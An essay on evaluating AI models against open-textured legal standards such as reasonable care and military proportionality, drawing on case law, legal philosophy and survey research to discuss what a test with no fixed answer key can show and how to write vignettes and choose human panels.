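# Testing AI Judgment Against Standards That Have No Single Right Answer

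## Standards the law leaves open on purpose

Researchers usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) model by comparing its answers with an answer key. That works for arithmetic and for precise legal rules, such as a speed limit of 50, which a driver doing 60 has clearly broken. It works badly for standards such as "reasonable care" or "excessive" harm, because legislators and courts deliberately leave their content to the judgment of whoever applies them. Competent people disagree about how these standards apply to the same facts. Anyone who wants to rely on a model for such judgments therefore has to decide first what would make an answer good.

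Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, describe a division commander ordered to capture a town that holds both civilians and enemy fighters. The commander can bomb enemy positions from the air, as far as they can be identified, or send troops to take the town house by house. Bombing protects the soldiers but puts the residents in much greater danger. Suppose two equally experienced officers read the same file, and one approves the bombardment because street fighting would kill many soldiers, while the other refuses because sparing those soldiers would endanger civilians. Neither has misread the treaties. Bohrer and Osiel find "no clear answers" in international law on how far a state may go in protecting its soldiers when doing so puts civilians at risk.

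If an AI model reads the file and approves, a marker will score it right or wrong depending on which officer's decision is the answer key. Giving half a mark for agreeing with either officer does not help, because choosing by coin toss would also get half a mark.

Real reviewers split in the same way. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched two guided bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and both struck a passenger train, killing at least ten people. A committee that reported in 2000 to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) agreed that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the first bomb did not give sufficient grounds for an investigation. Its members had the same footage and reports but disagreed about recklessness in the use of the second bomb, which is a different legal question from the balance of harm and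 advantage.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a norm a *rule* if its content is set in advance. A *discretionary standard* (or "standard") leaves its content to the judgment of whoever applies it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) describes the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or jury gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the court that later reviews the decision. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be simple or elaborate.

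One reason lawmakers choose a standard, even though a rule is easier to use, is that nobody can list all the cases in advance. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the report of a 2016 expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) co-hosted, explains that the drafters of the law on attacks kept its wording general and flexible so that it could adapt to all situations. Another reason is that a standard can be fairer in particular circumstances, because rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. For example, a speed limit of 50 penalises driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn but allows 49 in fog. *Rule by Reasonableness* (2014) makes a similar case for reasonableness, which lets judges and juries specify the law in a particular context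 and draw on community standards when they do.

Another reason to leave a standard open is to keep people from exploiting a precise limit. Under a rule, someone who knows the limit can go right up to it without penalty, even if what they do is harmful. A standard has no such limit, but this also gives honest people less warning. Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely when they can find out what the rules require with little effort or expense.

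A vague standard still rules things out. Zipursky (2015), in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, criticizes legal theorists for confusing three properties of the word "reasonable", namely being vague, having several meanings, and having no meaning. In Zipursky's example, twelve dollars is a reasonable price for a large pizza but not for a loaf of bread. The ICTY committee gave two military examples. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump off limits. These are *clear cases*, on which nearly all competent judges agree, and a tester can write an answer key for them. Competent judges split on *borderline cases*, so a tester who writes a fixed key for those turns the standard back into a rule.

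### Three standards in use

The *reasonable person* is the imagined ordinary, careful person against whom courts measure conduct, especially in negligence, the law of careless injury. A jury asks whether the defendant took the care such a person would have taken in the same circumstances. Similar wording governs how long a contract offer stays open, what fees a lawyer may charge and which searches the police may carry out.

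*Proportionality in war* limits attacks on military targets that will also hurt civilians. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and Gisel stresses that commanders have to make them with the information reasonably available at the time. Deaths that nobody could have foreseen therefore don't make an attack disproportionate, and an attack that was disproportionate when launched remains so even if it happens to miss. The ICTY committee proposed that harm and advantage should be weighed from the viewpoint of a *reasonable military commander*, an imagined competent commander with the information available at the time. It expected such commanders to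 agree in many cases and to argue over close ones. The criminal version of the rule, in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, is harder to violate because the harm must be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage. Asking a model whether an attack was unlawful is therefore a different test from asking whether it was a war crime.

*Proportionality in public law* shares the name but little of the structure. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use slightly different versions of it to decide, in stages, whether a government may limit a right. Suppose a city bans demonstrations outside a hospital at night. The court asks whether the goal is worthy (patients need sleep), whether the ban is suitable (it would reduce the noise), whether it is necessary (a ban on loudspeakers might work as well and restrict less), and finally whether the added quiet justifies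 the limit on protest. A measure must pass every stage. Evidence can help with suitability, which is largely a question of fact. The last stage is mostly a question of value, so two judges who agree on all the earlier stages can still disagree on the last.

### What people do, or what they should do

Lawyers disagree about whether "reasonable" means roughly what people ordinarily do (the statistical view) or what they ought to do (the prescriptive view). Scholars often trace the statistical view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote of a "certain average of conduct". The best-known prescriptive theory is economic. Under its formula, taken from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is unreasonable when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $200 fence would remove a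 1% chance of a $50,000 injury, PL is $500 and the owner should have built the fence. Under rival prescriptive theories, many of them Kantian, reasonableness depends on whether someone imposed a significant risk on others without their consent, and the burden of avoiding that risk has little or no weight.

The standard objection to the statistical view is that whole groups can be careless together. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboat owners argued that boats like theirs did not usually carry reliable radios. Hand answered that some precautions are so imperative that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it. Lord Reed, in the UK Supreme Court in 2014, went further and held that evidence from real people about how they would have acted is irrelevant, because the court itself applies the legal standard. If Lord Reed is right, a survey of ordinary people cannot establish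 the correct answers for an AI test. It can only show what ordinary people think, which is still worth knowing where juries decide.

*How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) defends a mixture of the two views and tests it in three online experiments. In the first, 48 participants gave the reasonable amount of twenty things, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal amounts that participants in an earlier study had given. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items, and for 18 when 59 other people answered as if they were on a jury. The third experiment, with 217 participants, used thirteen quantities closer to real disputes, such as days to accept a contract offer and weeks of building delay. The reasonable amount fell in between for 11 of the 13, with or without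 the jury framing. For the time allowed to return a product, people put the average at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable at five. By chance alone, about a third of the items would fall in the middle.

The pattern is strong, though less consistent than the headline counts suggest. For the thirteen legal quantities without the jury framing, people's ideals alone predicted the figures they called reasonable almost as well as ideals and averages together. With the framing, both ideals and averages mattered, but ideals mattered more. Tobia also uses group means, so a mean of five weeks could come from people who each blend the average with the ideal, or from a group in which some say four and others say six. An AI that matched the mean might therefore give an answer that hardly anyone gave.

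Studies of verdicts, as opposed to quantities, have produced differing results. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), Jaeger found across four experiments that lay judgments of negligence depended on what other people do and not on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger gave 1,046 participants simple cases with full information on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). These participants judged conduct more unreasonable when B was less than PL. They also gave the risk, and especially the probability of harm, more weight than the formula allows, even when told what the cost-benefit calculation recommended. The two results need not conflict, but they suggest that what people treat as relevant depends a good deal on what information the case description gives them.

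### Why the answer key is missing

The phrase "no right answer" covers three different situations, and each calls for different marking. Testers tend to apply the phrase to such questions without saying which situation they mean.

Sometimes a question has an answer that nobody knows. After the Grdelica attack, a German critic, Ekkehard Wenz, argued that the person guiding the bombs had considerably longer to react than NATO had suggested. The committee put the time at probably less than 7 or 8 seconds, even on Wenz's figures. The true time was a fact, whether or not anyone could recover it. Such gaps are common in war because, as Gisel notes, armed forces do not publish what the commander knew. More evidence would fill them, and whoever writes a test case can fill them by stating the facts.

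Sometimes the norm permits several answers. Zipursky distinguishes an "optimizing" use of "reasonable", which picks out one best point, from a use that covers a range of acceptable answers. American statutes contain both uses. One has a regulator set "the just and reasonable rate", while another refers to "a reasonable rate" of return. Where the norm covers a range, two decision-makers can differ and both be right. Appeal courts rely on this idea whenever they review someone else's discretion. The *permissible range* is the set of answers that a competent decision-maker could lawfully give, and a fair marker passes any answer within it.

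The range of acceptable answers can be narrower than the range of opinion. A 1987 ICRC commentary advises that civilians' interests should prevail when there is reason to hesitate about an attack. A grader who accepts that advice will fail an officer who approved a bombardment in a doubtful case. The officer can reply that the treaty forbids excessive harm but has no rule that civilians' interests prevail when the case is doubtful.

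People also sometimes disagree about values. Bohrer and Osiel describe a dispute over how a state should weigh its own soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin put the soldiers first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer put the civilians first in virtually every case. David Luban gives soldiers' lives some weight but holds that protecting civilians must generally take priority. More facts about the town would not settle this dispute, and none of these writers considers the opposing view acceptable. The ICTY committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian injury against military gain in the same way. Choosing which people to compare an AI against therefore also means choosing values.

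One case can contain all of this. The two officers may differ in their guesses about how many fighters remain in the town, or they may both think either plan is lawful but prefer different ones, or they may value soldiers' lives differently. An answer of "approve" or "refuse" alone is not enough to tell which of these explains their disagreement.

### Hart, Dworkin and the right answer

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether borderline cases have right answers at all. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a settled core and an uncertain edge, which he called *open texture*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. The lawmakers never thought about toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for children's play. In Hart's view, a judge who faces such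 a case has to choose, and the choice makes a little new law. Hart thought lawmakers use this openness deliberately when they set standards such as due care, in fields where they know beforehand that cases will vary too much for rules.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor in the Oxford chair of jurisprudence, denied that judges run out of law in this way. On Dworkin's account, law contains principles as well as rules, and judges must turn to those principles to apply a word like "reasonable". The right decision follows from the best overall justification of the existing law, which an ideal judge with unlimited time, whom Dworkin named Hercules, could work out. Dworkin compared judges to a sergeant ordered to pick the five most experienced soldiers for a patrol. The sergeant must use judgment, and others may dispute the choice, but it can be wrong, unlike the choice of a sergeant ordered to pick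 any five.

Critics reply that some considerations share no common scale, so nothing could make one way of balancing them the best. The ICTY committee's remark that proportionality compares "unlike quantities and values" supports this view. Dworkin answered that being unable to prove which side is right does not show that neither is, so anyone who claims that a question has no right answer needs a separate argument for that claim.

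The dispute changes what a test score means. If Hart is right, a borderline case has no existing answer for a model to find, and a test can only check whether the model stayed within the choices the law leaves open and attended to the right considerations. If Dworkin is right, many of these cases do have correct answers, but nobody can look them up. A model that disagrees with every human judge might then be correct, and agreement with them is at most evidence of correctness. Under either view, a majority of judges is not *ground truth*, an answer known to be correct independently of the people whose judgment is being tested.

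Under Dworkin's position, the law can still permit a range of choices. There may be a single right answer to whether the law allows the commander to bombard the town, even if it also allows the house-to-house assault. Which of the two the commander should choose is a separate question that needs a different answer key in a test.

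## Deciding what a test should show

The claim that a model has good judgment is too vague to test. It could mean that the model only gives answers a competent person could defend, or that its answers to hard cases split about as people's do, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A tester has to pick the claim before writing any cases, because the claim determines what the cases must contain and what to ask the *panel*, the people whose judgments the tester compares with the model's.

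Courts have worked on a similar problem for decades. Judges regularly review decisions that the law leaves to someone else, and they have found ways to fault such a decision without naming a single correct answer.

### How courts review someone else's choice

In Great Britain, an employer who dismisses a worker for misconduct must act reasonably in treating the misconduct as a sufficient reason. The leading case is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Iceland Frozen Foods Ltd v Jones* (1982), about a night shift foreman who was dismissed for failing to operate the security system and for taking part in an attempted deception. Mr Justice Browne-Wilkinson wrote that a tribunal must not substitute its own view of the right course for the employer's. In many cases there is a "band of reasonable responses", within which one employer might reasonably dismiss the worker and another might reasonably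 keep them. A dismissal is fair if it falls within the band and unfair otherwise.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Beedell v. West Ferry Printers Ltd* (2000) shows how the band applies. James Beedell had worked for a newspaper printer for two decades with a spotless record when the company dismissed him over a fight with a colleague. The employment tribunal that first heard the claim would not have dismissed him, but it found the dismissal fair because it considered the case marginal, with dismissing him and keeping him both reasonable choices. The appeal judges pointed out that one panel of reasonable tribunal members might have kept Beedell and another might have dismissed him. If members decided such cases by their own preferences, the result would depend on who heard them.

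An AI tester has to choose between the same two questions. Ten panel members might all say they would have kept Beedell, yet agree that a reasonable employer could have dismissed him. A tester who asks only "What would you do?" learns what the panel prefers, but not where the band of reasonable responses ends.

Reviewers can disagree about that too. The English schools inspectorate dismissed an inspector for brushing rainwater off a child's head. It had no formal policy against such contact, according to the law firm Wrigleys, but an employment tribunal still placed the dismissal inside the band of reasonable responses. Two higher courts found it unfair, most recently the Court of Appeal in *Hewston v Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills* (2025).

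Trade unionists have long complained that the band favours employers, and in 1999 a senior judge objected that tribunals were upholding any dismissal that was not perverse. The Court of Appeal still reaffirmed the band in 2000, as the Law Gazette reported. The complaint also applies to AI testing, because a pass shows less when the tester accepts a wider band.

The judges in *Beedell* compared the band to the test for medical negligence in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants, at a time when doctors disagreed about using them. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent merely because other doctors take the opposite view. The responsible body does not have to be a majority.

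*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited how far courts must defer to professional opinion. A two-year-old with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to attend, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted a breathing tube. Browne-Wilkinson, by then a judge in the House of Lords, held that a court must be satisfied that the experts have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a court may reject a professional opinion because it cannot withstand logical analysis. The House of Lords accepted the expert opinion supporting the hospital in *Bolitho*, and the hospital won.

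Counting how many doctors support each answer therefore cannot establish the permissible range. The range may include an answer that one doctor in ten supports and may occasionally exclude one that nine in ten support.

American appeal courts review sentences using a test called *abuse of discretion*. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), Brian Gall had sold ecstasy for seven months as a student, then quit, finished his degree and started a business. Sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the trial judge imposed 36 months of probation. An appeal court called this a 100% departure from the guidelines and demanded extraordinary circumstances to justify it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling. It told appeal courts to look first for procedural errors, such as miscalculating the guideline range, ignoring a factor that the statute lists, relying on clearly mistaken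 facts or failing to explain the sentence. They should then ask whether the sentence itself is reasonable. They may not overturn it just because they might reasonably have chosen a different one.

The freedom this gives a trial judge depends on the type of decision. In *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion*, a talk to federal appeal judges, Rosenberg (1975) graded discretion from rulings that are almost immune to reversal down to rulings that appeal courts overturn whenever they disagree. He could find no meaning in the phrase "abuse of discretion".

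Rosenberg also distinguished two meanings of "discretion". In the first, no fixed legal standard controls the decision. In the second, appeal judges think the decision was wrong but leave it alone, which gives the trial judge "a limited right to be wrong". In explaining why appeal judges should hold back, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Gall* that the trial judge sees and hears the evidence, and that trial judges sentence far more people than appeal judges do (117 defendants a year, on average). A model that has read a one-page summary has no such advantage. A tester can therefore accept a range of answers from the model where the standard is open, but has no obvious reason to also excuse answers that seem wrong, as an appeal judge might for a trial judge.

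### What an attacker could have expected

Most wartime decisions never reach a tribunal, and the legal tests for them come from a handful of sources. The ICTY committee that examined the NATO bombing in 2000 proposed judging such decisions from the viewpoint of a reasonable military commander. Three years later, the same tribunal's judges tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. When they considered the shelling of a football match, the judges accepted that a significant number of soldiers were there, but held that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly be excessive.

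*Empathy at War* argues that asking whether an act was reasonable is different from asking whether a commander acted as a reasonable commander would have, because only the second question makes the assessor take the commander's perspective. If a panel answers one question and the model answers the other, their disagreement may come from the difference in wording.

Commanders' freedom of judgment also depends on how they reach their decisions. A post in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on a report by Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes "excessive" as a wide but not indeterminate standard. Attackers have a fairly broad margin of judgment, provided they do what is required to collect information and then assess it reasonably and in good faith. A test that gives the model a complete file and asks for a verdict does not test how the model collects information.

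A conviction under the Rome Statute's "clearly excessive" test also requires that the attacker knew the attack would cause such harm, whereas the *Galić* judges asked what a reasonable person could have expected. The EJIL: Talk! post finds no indication that the ordinary treaty rule requires even a significant imbalance. A tester who uses the criminal threshold can therefore claim that a model avoids approving war crimes, but not that it stays within the law.

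### The 200-metre rule

A tester who finds this too loose may want to replace the standard with a number. Judges at the ICTY did something similar in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. They had to decide whether his forces had attacked the towns unlawfully or had aimed at military targets and sometimes missed.

The trial judges settled on a margin of error of 200 metres. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*, they treated a shell that landed within that distance of a legitimate target as aimed at it, and counted shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They had also found that the Croatian army could not spot moving targets in the towns, such as police vehicles, so moving targets could not explain the distant impacts. In April 2011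 they convicted Gotovina and a second general, Mladen Markač.

In November 2012 the ICTY appeal judges held unanimously that the 200-metre standard was an error. Expert witnesses had described things that affect accuracy, such as wind speed, but no evidence pointed to 200 metres, and the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it. The appeal judges then acquitted both men by three votes to two. A critique published by the Serbian website Peščanik objects that the majority did not replace the standard it removed with a proper one. It also argues that the majority should otherwise have left the trial judges' findings alone, unless no reasonable judge could have reached them on all the evidence.

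A numerical margin could have made sense, because artillery has a measurable error that experts could have estimated for a particular gun, distance and wind. The trial judges went wrong by using a figure with no source and resting much of the case on it. A tester would repeat the mistake by marking a model wrong whenever it approved a strike with more than, say, five expected civilian deaths. The results would look exact, but five deaths might be excessive for destroying one truck and not for stopping an armoured division.

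In *Gall*, the U.S. Supreme Court raised a related objection to measuring departures from sentencing guidelines as percentages. Probation is always a 100% departure by that measure, whether the guidelines recommend one month in prison or a hundred years.

### Five claims a test can support

The most modest claim is that the model stays inside the permissible range. This is the claim in *Iceland* and *Bolam*, and it suits a model that will make or recommend decisions where the law allows more than one answer. But if the only possible answers are yes and no, both are within the range in a borderline case such as Beedell's, so a model that answered at random would pass. A yes-or-no range test therefore needs clear cases, where one of the two answers is outside the range.

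A second claim is that the model's answers vary as people's do. If 60% of employers would dismiss a worker on certain facts, the model should dismiss about 60% of the time, or should estimate that 60% of employers would. Courts do not require this of anyone whose decisions they review. Matching this variation is useful mainly for prediction, such as when a lawyer wants to know how juries are likely to see a case.

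It can also reveal a problem that a range test misses. In the January 2000 *Kupreškić* judgment, ICTY trial judges suggested that repeated attacks might be unlawful in their cumulative effect even if each one fell in a grey area. The ICTY committee read this narrowly and replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. Still, a model that always chooses the harshest lawful option could affect a whole army's operations, whereas a commander who does the same affects one unit's.

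A test can also support the claim that the model responds to the right facts. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1992) treated this as separate from whether a decision falls within the permitted range. A trial judge can err by making a choice the law does not permit, but also by ignoring relevant evidence, unreasonably exaggerating a relevant factor or relying on a forbidden one. A tester can check a model for these errors in weighing facts by changing one fact at a time, even if people disagree about the right verdict.

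Another separate claim is that the model is consistent, meaning that it treats like cases alike. The trial judge in *Gall* asked about co-defendants who had received 30 and 35 months in prison, and learned that, unlike Gall, neither had left the conspiracy voluntarily. The U.S. Supreme Court approved of the judge's concern to avoid unwarranted similarities as well as unwarranted disparities. A model that gave every defendant 33 months would therefore also fail a test of consistency.

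The remaining claim is that the model's reasons and procedure are adequate. It corresponds to the first step of review in *Gall* and to the logical analysis in *Bolitho*. A court can overturn a sentence within the permitted range if the judge miscalculated the guidelines. Likewise, a tester can fail an acceptable verdict if the model reached it by misreading the file.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a model reads 100 files about workers who fought on the job. Each case is marginal, and 60% of reasonable employers would dismiss the worker. The model dismisses the 60 workers who hold union office and keeps the 40 who don't. Every answer is still inside the band, and the overall dismissal rate matches the employers'. The model also gives the same answer if someone submits a file again, and it justifies each dismissal with a sensible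 paragraph about violence at work.

British law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for union activities. Beedell, a union representative, alleged that this was the real reason for his dismissal, but the tribunal rejected the allegation. The model in the example passes on range and overall dismissal rate but fails on responding to the right facts. Its written reasons look adequate only to a reader who sees one file at a time. A tester could expose the problem by removing the employee's union role from a file and changing nothing else.

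Some claims also conflict. To reproduce the employers' split in its verdicts on a single file, the model would have to dismiss the same worker in about six runs out of ten, which is inconsistent. It can be consistent and also reproduce the split only if it gives a steady verdict and separately estimates how employers would divide. The tester has to say whether the claim is about the verdict or the estimate.

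The choice of claim depends on the standard and on what the model is for. If a jury will decide a negligence case, it is sensible to test whether the model matches the variation among ordinary people in applying the *reasonable person* standard. If judges will decide, and they share Lord Reed's view that evidence about ordinary people is irrelevant, the tester should look at range and at the response to relevant facts. Range also suits the conduct of employers and doctors, although *Bolitho* means that a tester of medical judgment must examine the reasons too. Consistency matters more in sentencing than in most fields because defendants can compare their punishments.

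For proportionality in war, a tester can claim that the model stays within the acceptable range on clear cases. On borderline cases, the safer claim is that the model responds to the right facts and follows a sound procedure. Matching commanders' decisions would be weaker evidence than it seems. The EJIL: Talk! post reports that members of armed forces could not give Chatham House examples of excessive harm, partly because the information was classified and partly because armed forces often set themselves stricter limits than the law does. A model that matched their decisions might therefore have learned military policy rather than the legal limit.

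A test of proportionality in public law should look first at the model's reasons and procedure. A model that upholds the ban on demonstrations outside the hospital without considering whether a ban on loudspeakers would be enough has skipped the necessity stage, even if every judge on the panel would also have upheld the ban.

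## Writing the cases and choosing the human panel

A *vignette* is a short written case, and testers often write several versions that differ in a single detail. The wording affects what the answers mean. If a case about an air strike does not say how long the target will stay useful to the enemy, one reader may assume an hour and another a month, and they may disagree about the strike even though they weigh lives and military gain the same way.

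### Writing the case

A vignette about a strike should end at the moment of decision, because the law judges an attack by what the attacker expected. Readers who know the outcome may judge differently. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg's *How to make a reasonable person* cites earlier studies which found that knowing the outcome influences judgments of reasonableness. Pursuit's *Professor Tomer Broude* describes research on how the outcome can bias people's view of whether a military decision was proportionate, or even legal.

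The case still needs forecasts. According to Gisel, in one scenario at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, 20 to 30 civilians were in an apartment block above an enemy command post, and an air strike was very likely to kill or seriously injure half of them. A commander could really have an estimate like that. The case should also include the strike's chance of success, because a small but near-certain gain may deserve more weight than a large but doubtful one.

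Famous incidents make poor vignettes, so it is safer to invent the case. An officer who recognises the train at Grdelica will remember the deaths, and a model has probably read about them in training.

The case must also contain the facts that the standard makes relevant. For negligence, these include the three quantities in Learned Hand's formula. For a strike, they include what the target would contribute to the enemy's future operations. Experts at the ICRC meeting noted that the value of killing an armed group's leader depends on factors such as how easily the group could replace the leader, not on what the leader did in the past. The circumstances of the target's current activity also matter, since killing two snipers has less military value if the soldiers they are shooting at are inside an armoured vehicle.

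Details about the people in a case need care too. Wu and colleagues wrote 11 stories about people whose actions led to harm, including one about Nadia, who shoots her abusive husband when he attacks her. They gave each person 15 features: five demographic ones such as age, five tastes or personality traits, and five actions. Fifty participants chose the features that a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and they selected 59%. Another 50 chose the features that a reasonable person would not share, and they selected only 6%, nearly all of them actions.

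People seem to build the reasonable person by starting with the defendant and correcting whatever is unusual and within the defendant's control. Mentioning that a careless driver is timid and 34 years old may therefore change the standard readers apply to the driver. Wu and colleagues hid each story before asking a true-or-false question about it, and they excluded anyone who got more than two of the eleven wrong. A panel of busy officers needs a similar check.

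A test needs both clear and borderline cases. Military manuals are a good source of clear ones. Gisel's examples of disproportionate attacks include bombarding a village because of a single sniper and destroying a whole town to eliminate a small pocket of enemy forces. An example of a proportionate attack is one on an oil depot that is vital to the enemy, even though it might damage a few houses nearby. Gisel warns that some of the manuals' disproportionate attacks would break a different rule, the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. A model could reject those attacks without weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

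One expert at the meeting described a borderline case, a strike expected to kill Al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert thought it had no straightforward answer. Writers can easily misjudge which cases are clear, so a small pilot group should answer the cases first. If the group splits on a supposedly clear case, that case belongs with the borderline ones.

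To find out which facts influence a reader, the writer changes one fact and keeps the rest the same. In another ICRC scenario, an army considers destroying a power station to cut off an enemy command post. The follow-up questions vary whether the post has generators and whether another post would take over its work. But facts in war are often linked. A strike at night may spare civilians but also catch fewer fighters, so changing only the hour can alter both the harm and the military advantage. The writer therefore has to state the number of fighters and keep it the same in both versions.

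### Yes or no, a scale or a number

A yes-or-no question is closest to the decision a commander or juror has to make, but it hides how strongly people hold their views. In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed about 1,350 Americans a video of a police chase and asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that an officer was justified in endangering the fleeing driver's life to end the chase. About 75% agreed, but nearly a quarter of the sample agreed or disagreed only slightly, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

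A scale keeps that information but makes the verdict less clear. People may differ in what they mean by "slightly" or "moderately", and the law doesn't set a cutoff such as 3.5 out of 6. Averages can also mislead. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the reasonable person in a case should share a particular demographic feature of the defendant. The mean was 55, but many answers were close to 0 or 100.

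A number, such as the most civilian deaths a strike could justify, shows how far apart two people's judgments are. But experts may not have such a number in mind. Professor Sulitzeanu-Kenan of the Hebrew University told the Israel Democracy Institute that researchers had hoped experts would supply the coefficient for converting military value into permitted civilian casualties, "but they couldn't".

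Officers who do give a number for the limit of lawful harm may mistakenly give the one that determines who must approve a strike. Gisel reports that various armed forces require a higher commander's approval when a strike's expected civilian casualties exceed a set number. In recent conflicts that number has fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero.

Whichever form the tester chooses, it helps to ask about each part of the judgment separately. Some armed forces use a matrix that rates civilian harm and military advantage as low, medium or high. If panel members give those two ratings before their verdict, the tester can see whether they disagree about the harm, the military advantage or how to weigh one against the other.

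### The 2015 dispute over surveys

In 2015 at least two surveys about proportionality in war circulated through blogs, social media and email. They described hypothetical strikes with varying numbers of civilian casualties and asked whether each was proportionate. Law professors Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen criticised the surveys in *Surveying Proportionality*, published on Just Security. Janina Dill, an international relations scholar who had written one of the surveys, replied there in *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*.

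Blank, Corn and Jensen complained that the surveys gave only the target and the casualties, and accepted only yes-or-no answers. A commander would also want to know whether friendly troops were already fighting nearby, which weapons were available, how civilians moved at different times of day and whether there would be another chance to strike. They wrote that the only reasonable answer to the surveys' questions was "I need more information". They also pointed out that the surveys never used the treaty's word "excessive".

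Dill agreed that real decisions often depend on such things, but had left them out on purpose. After considering them all, someone still has to decide how much loss of life a military gain is worth, and Dill wanted to measure that decision. If the scenarios had described the tactical situation and the choice of weapons, the answers would partly have reflected how people interpreted those details. Dill also disputed the assumption that commanders never decide on so little information.

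An AI test can largely meet both concerns by stating conclusions instead of technical evidence. For example, "No smaller weapon is available in time" sums up a page of weapons data in terms civilians can understand. However, such a case does not test whether the model could have reached that conclusion from the data, as a test of a whole military workflow would.

Blank, Corn and Jensen also complained that the surveys encouraged people to judge attacks by their results. Civilian deaths are dramatic and easy to photograph, whereas outsiders often cannot see the military advantage. They feared that commanders would come to believe that others would judge them only on whether civilians had died, however carefully they had acted, and that enemies would gain a reason to surround themselves with civilians. Dill replied that results are often all that civilians have to go on, whether they watch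 a war from outside or live through it. The survey asked about the results of an attack, not whether the commander had acted reasonably.

That is a fair defence of an opinion survey, but it means the respondents were not applying the legal standard. Testers should not use their answers as the benchmark for whether a model judges as a *reasonable military commander* would.

The main disagreement was over who should answer. Blank, Corn and Jensen argued that the rule depends on the judgment of commanders, and that few members of the public understand the information commanders use or have experience applying it. Dill answered that weighing lives against military gain draws on people's basic moral commitments rather than technical skill, and that in some armed forces civilian politicians make the decision. Dill also thought that civilians bear some responsibility for wars fought in their name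 and would abdicate it by leaving these judgments to soldiers alone. Societies do not treat lay opinion as irrelevant to other moral questions that require expert knowledge.

Dill also argued on practical grounds that commanders benefit from knowing what the public will tolerate, because winning a war politically depends partly on whether people see it as legitimate. The project took soldiers into account by asking survey respondents about their military experience and, in the wider research, interviewing military practitioners in depth.

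Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Unreliable protection* (2020) found that experts and military officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant facts, but that neither group reached reasonable agreement. Expertise seems to help people recognise which facts matter, but not agree on how much weight to give them. Testers measuring judgment under the law of war should therefore recruit people with military expertise, but should not expect them to agree on the right answers. A civilian panel is useful for the separate question of what the public would accept.

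### What a reasonable commander is assumed to know

About twenty experts from 16 countries, including Dill, attended the ICRC's 2016 meeting. Several of them described the decision-maker in the legal standard as trained and experienced in the military art. One wanted to drop the reference to a military commander because it came from criminal law, whereas the treaty rule binds the parties to a conflict. The experts also discussed commanders who lack the necessary experience. Inexperience might affect a commander's own criminal guilt, but it would not necessarily reduce the responsibility of the state or armed group that put the commander in that position. A panel should therefore consist of people with the training the job requires, even if many who hold the job lack it.

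How much a commander can know depends on rank and circumstances. Senior officers usually have more information, and some writers hold them to a stricter standard for that reason. Soldiers caught in an ambush may be unable to raise their heads to look for civilians. If they call for artillery support, staff at an operations centre can quickly check whether the area is populated or contains protected buildings, and can consult an artillery specialist and a legal adviser. Officers planning a strike have more time and intelligence. Panel members should have experience of the kind of decision in the vignette, so a junior officer who has only led patrols is a poor choice to judge a planned strike on a headquarters. They should also receive the information that the decision-maker in the vignette would have.

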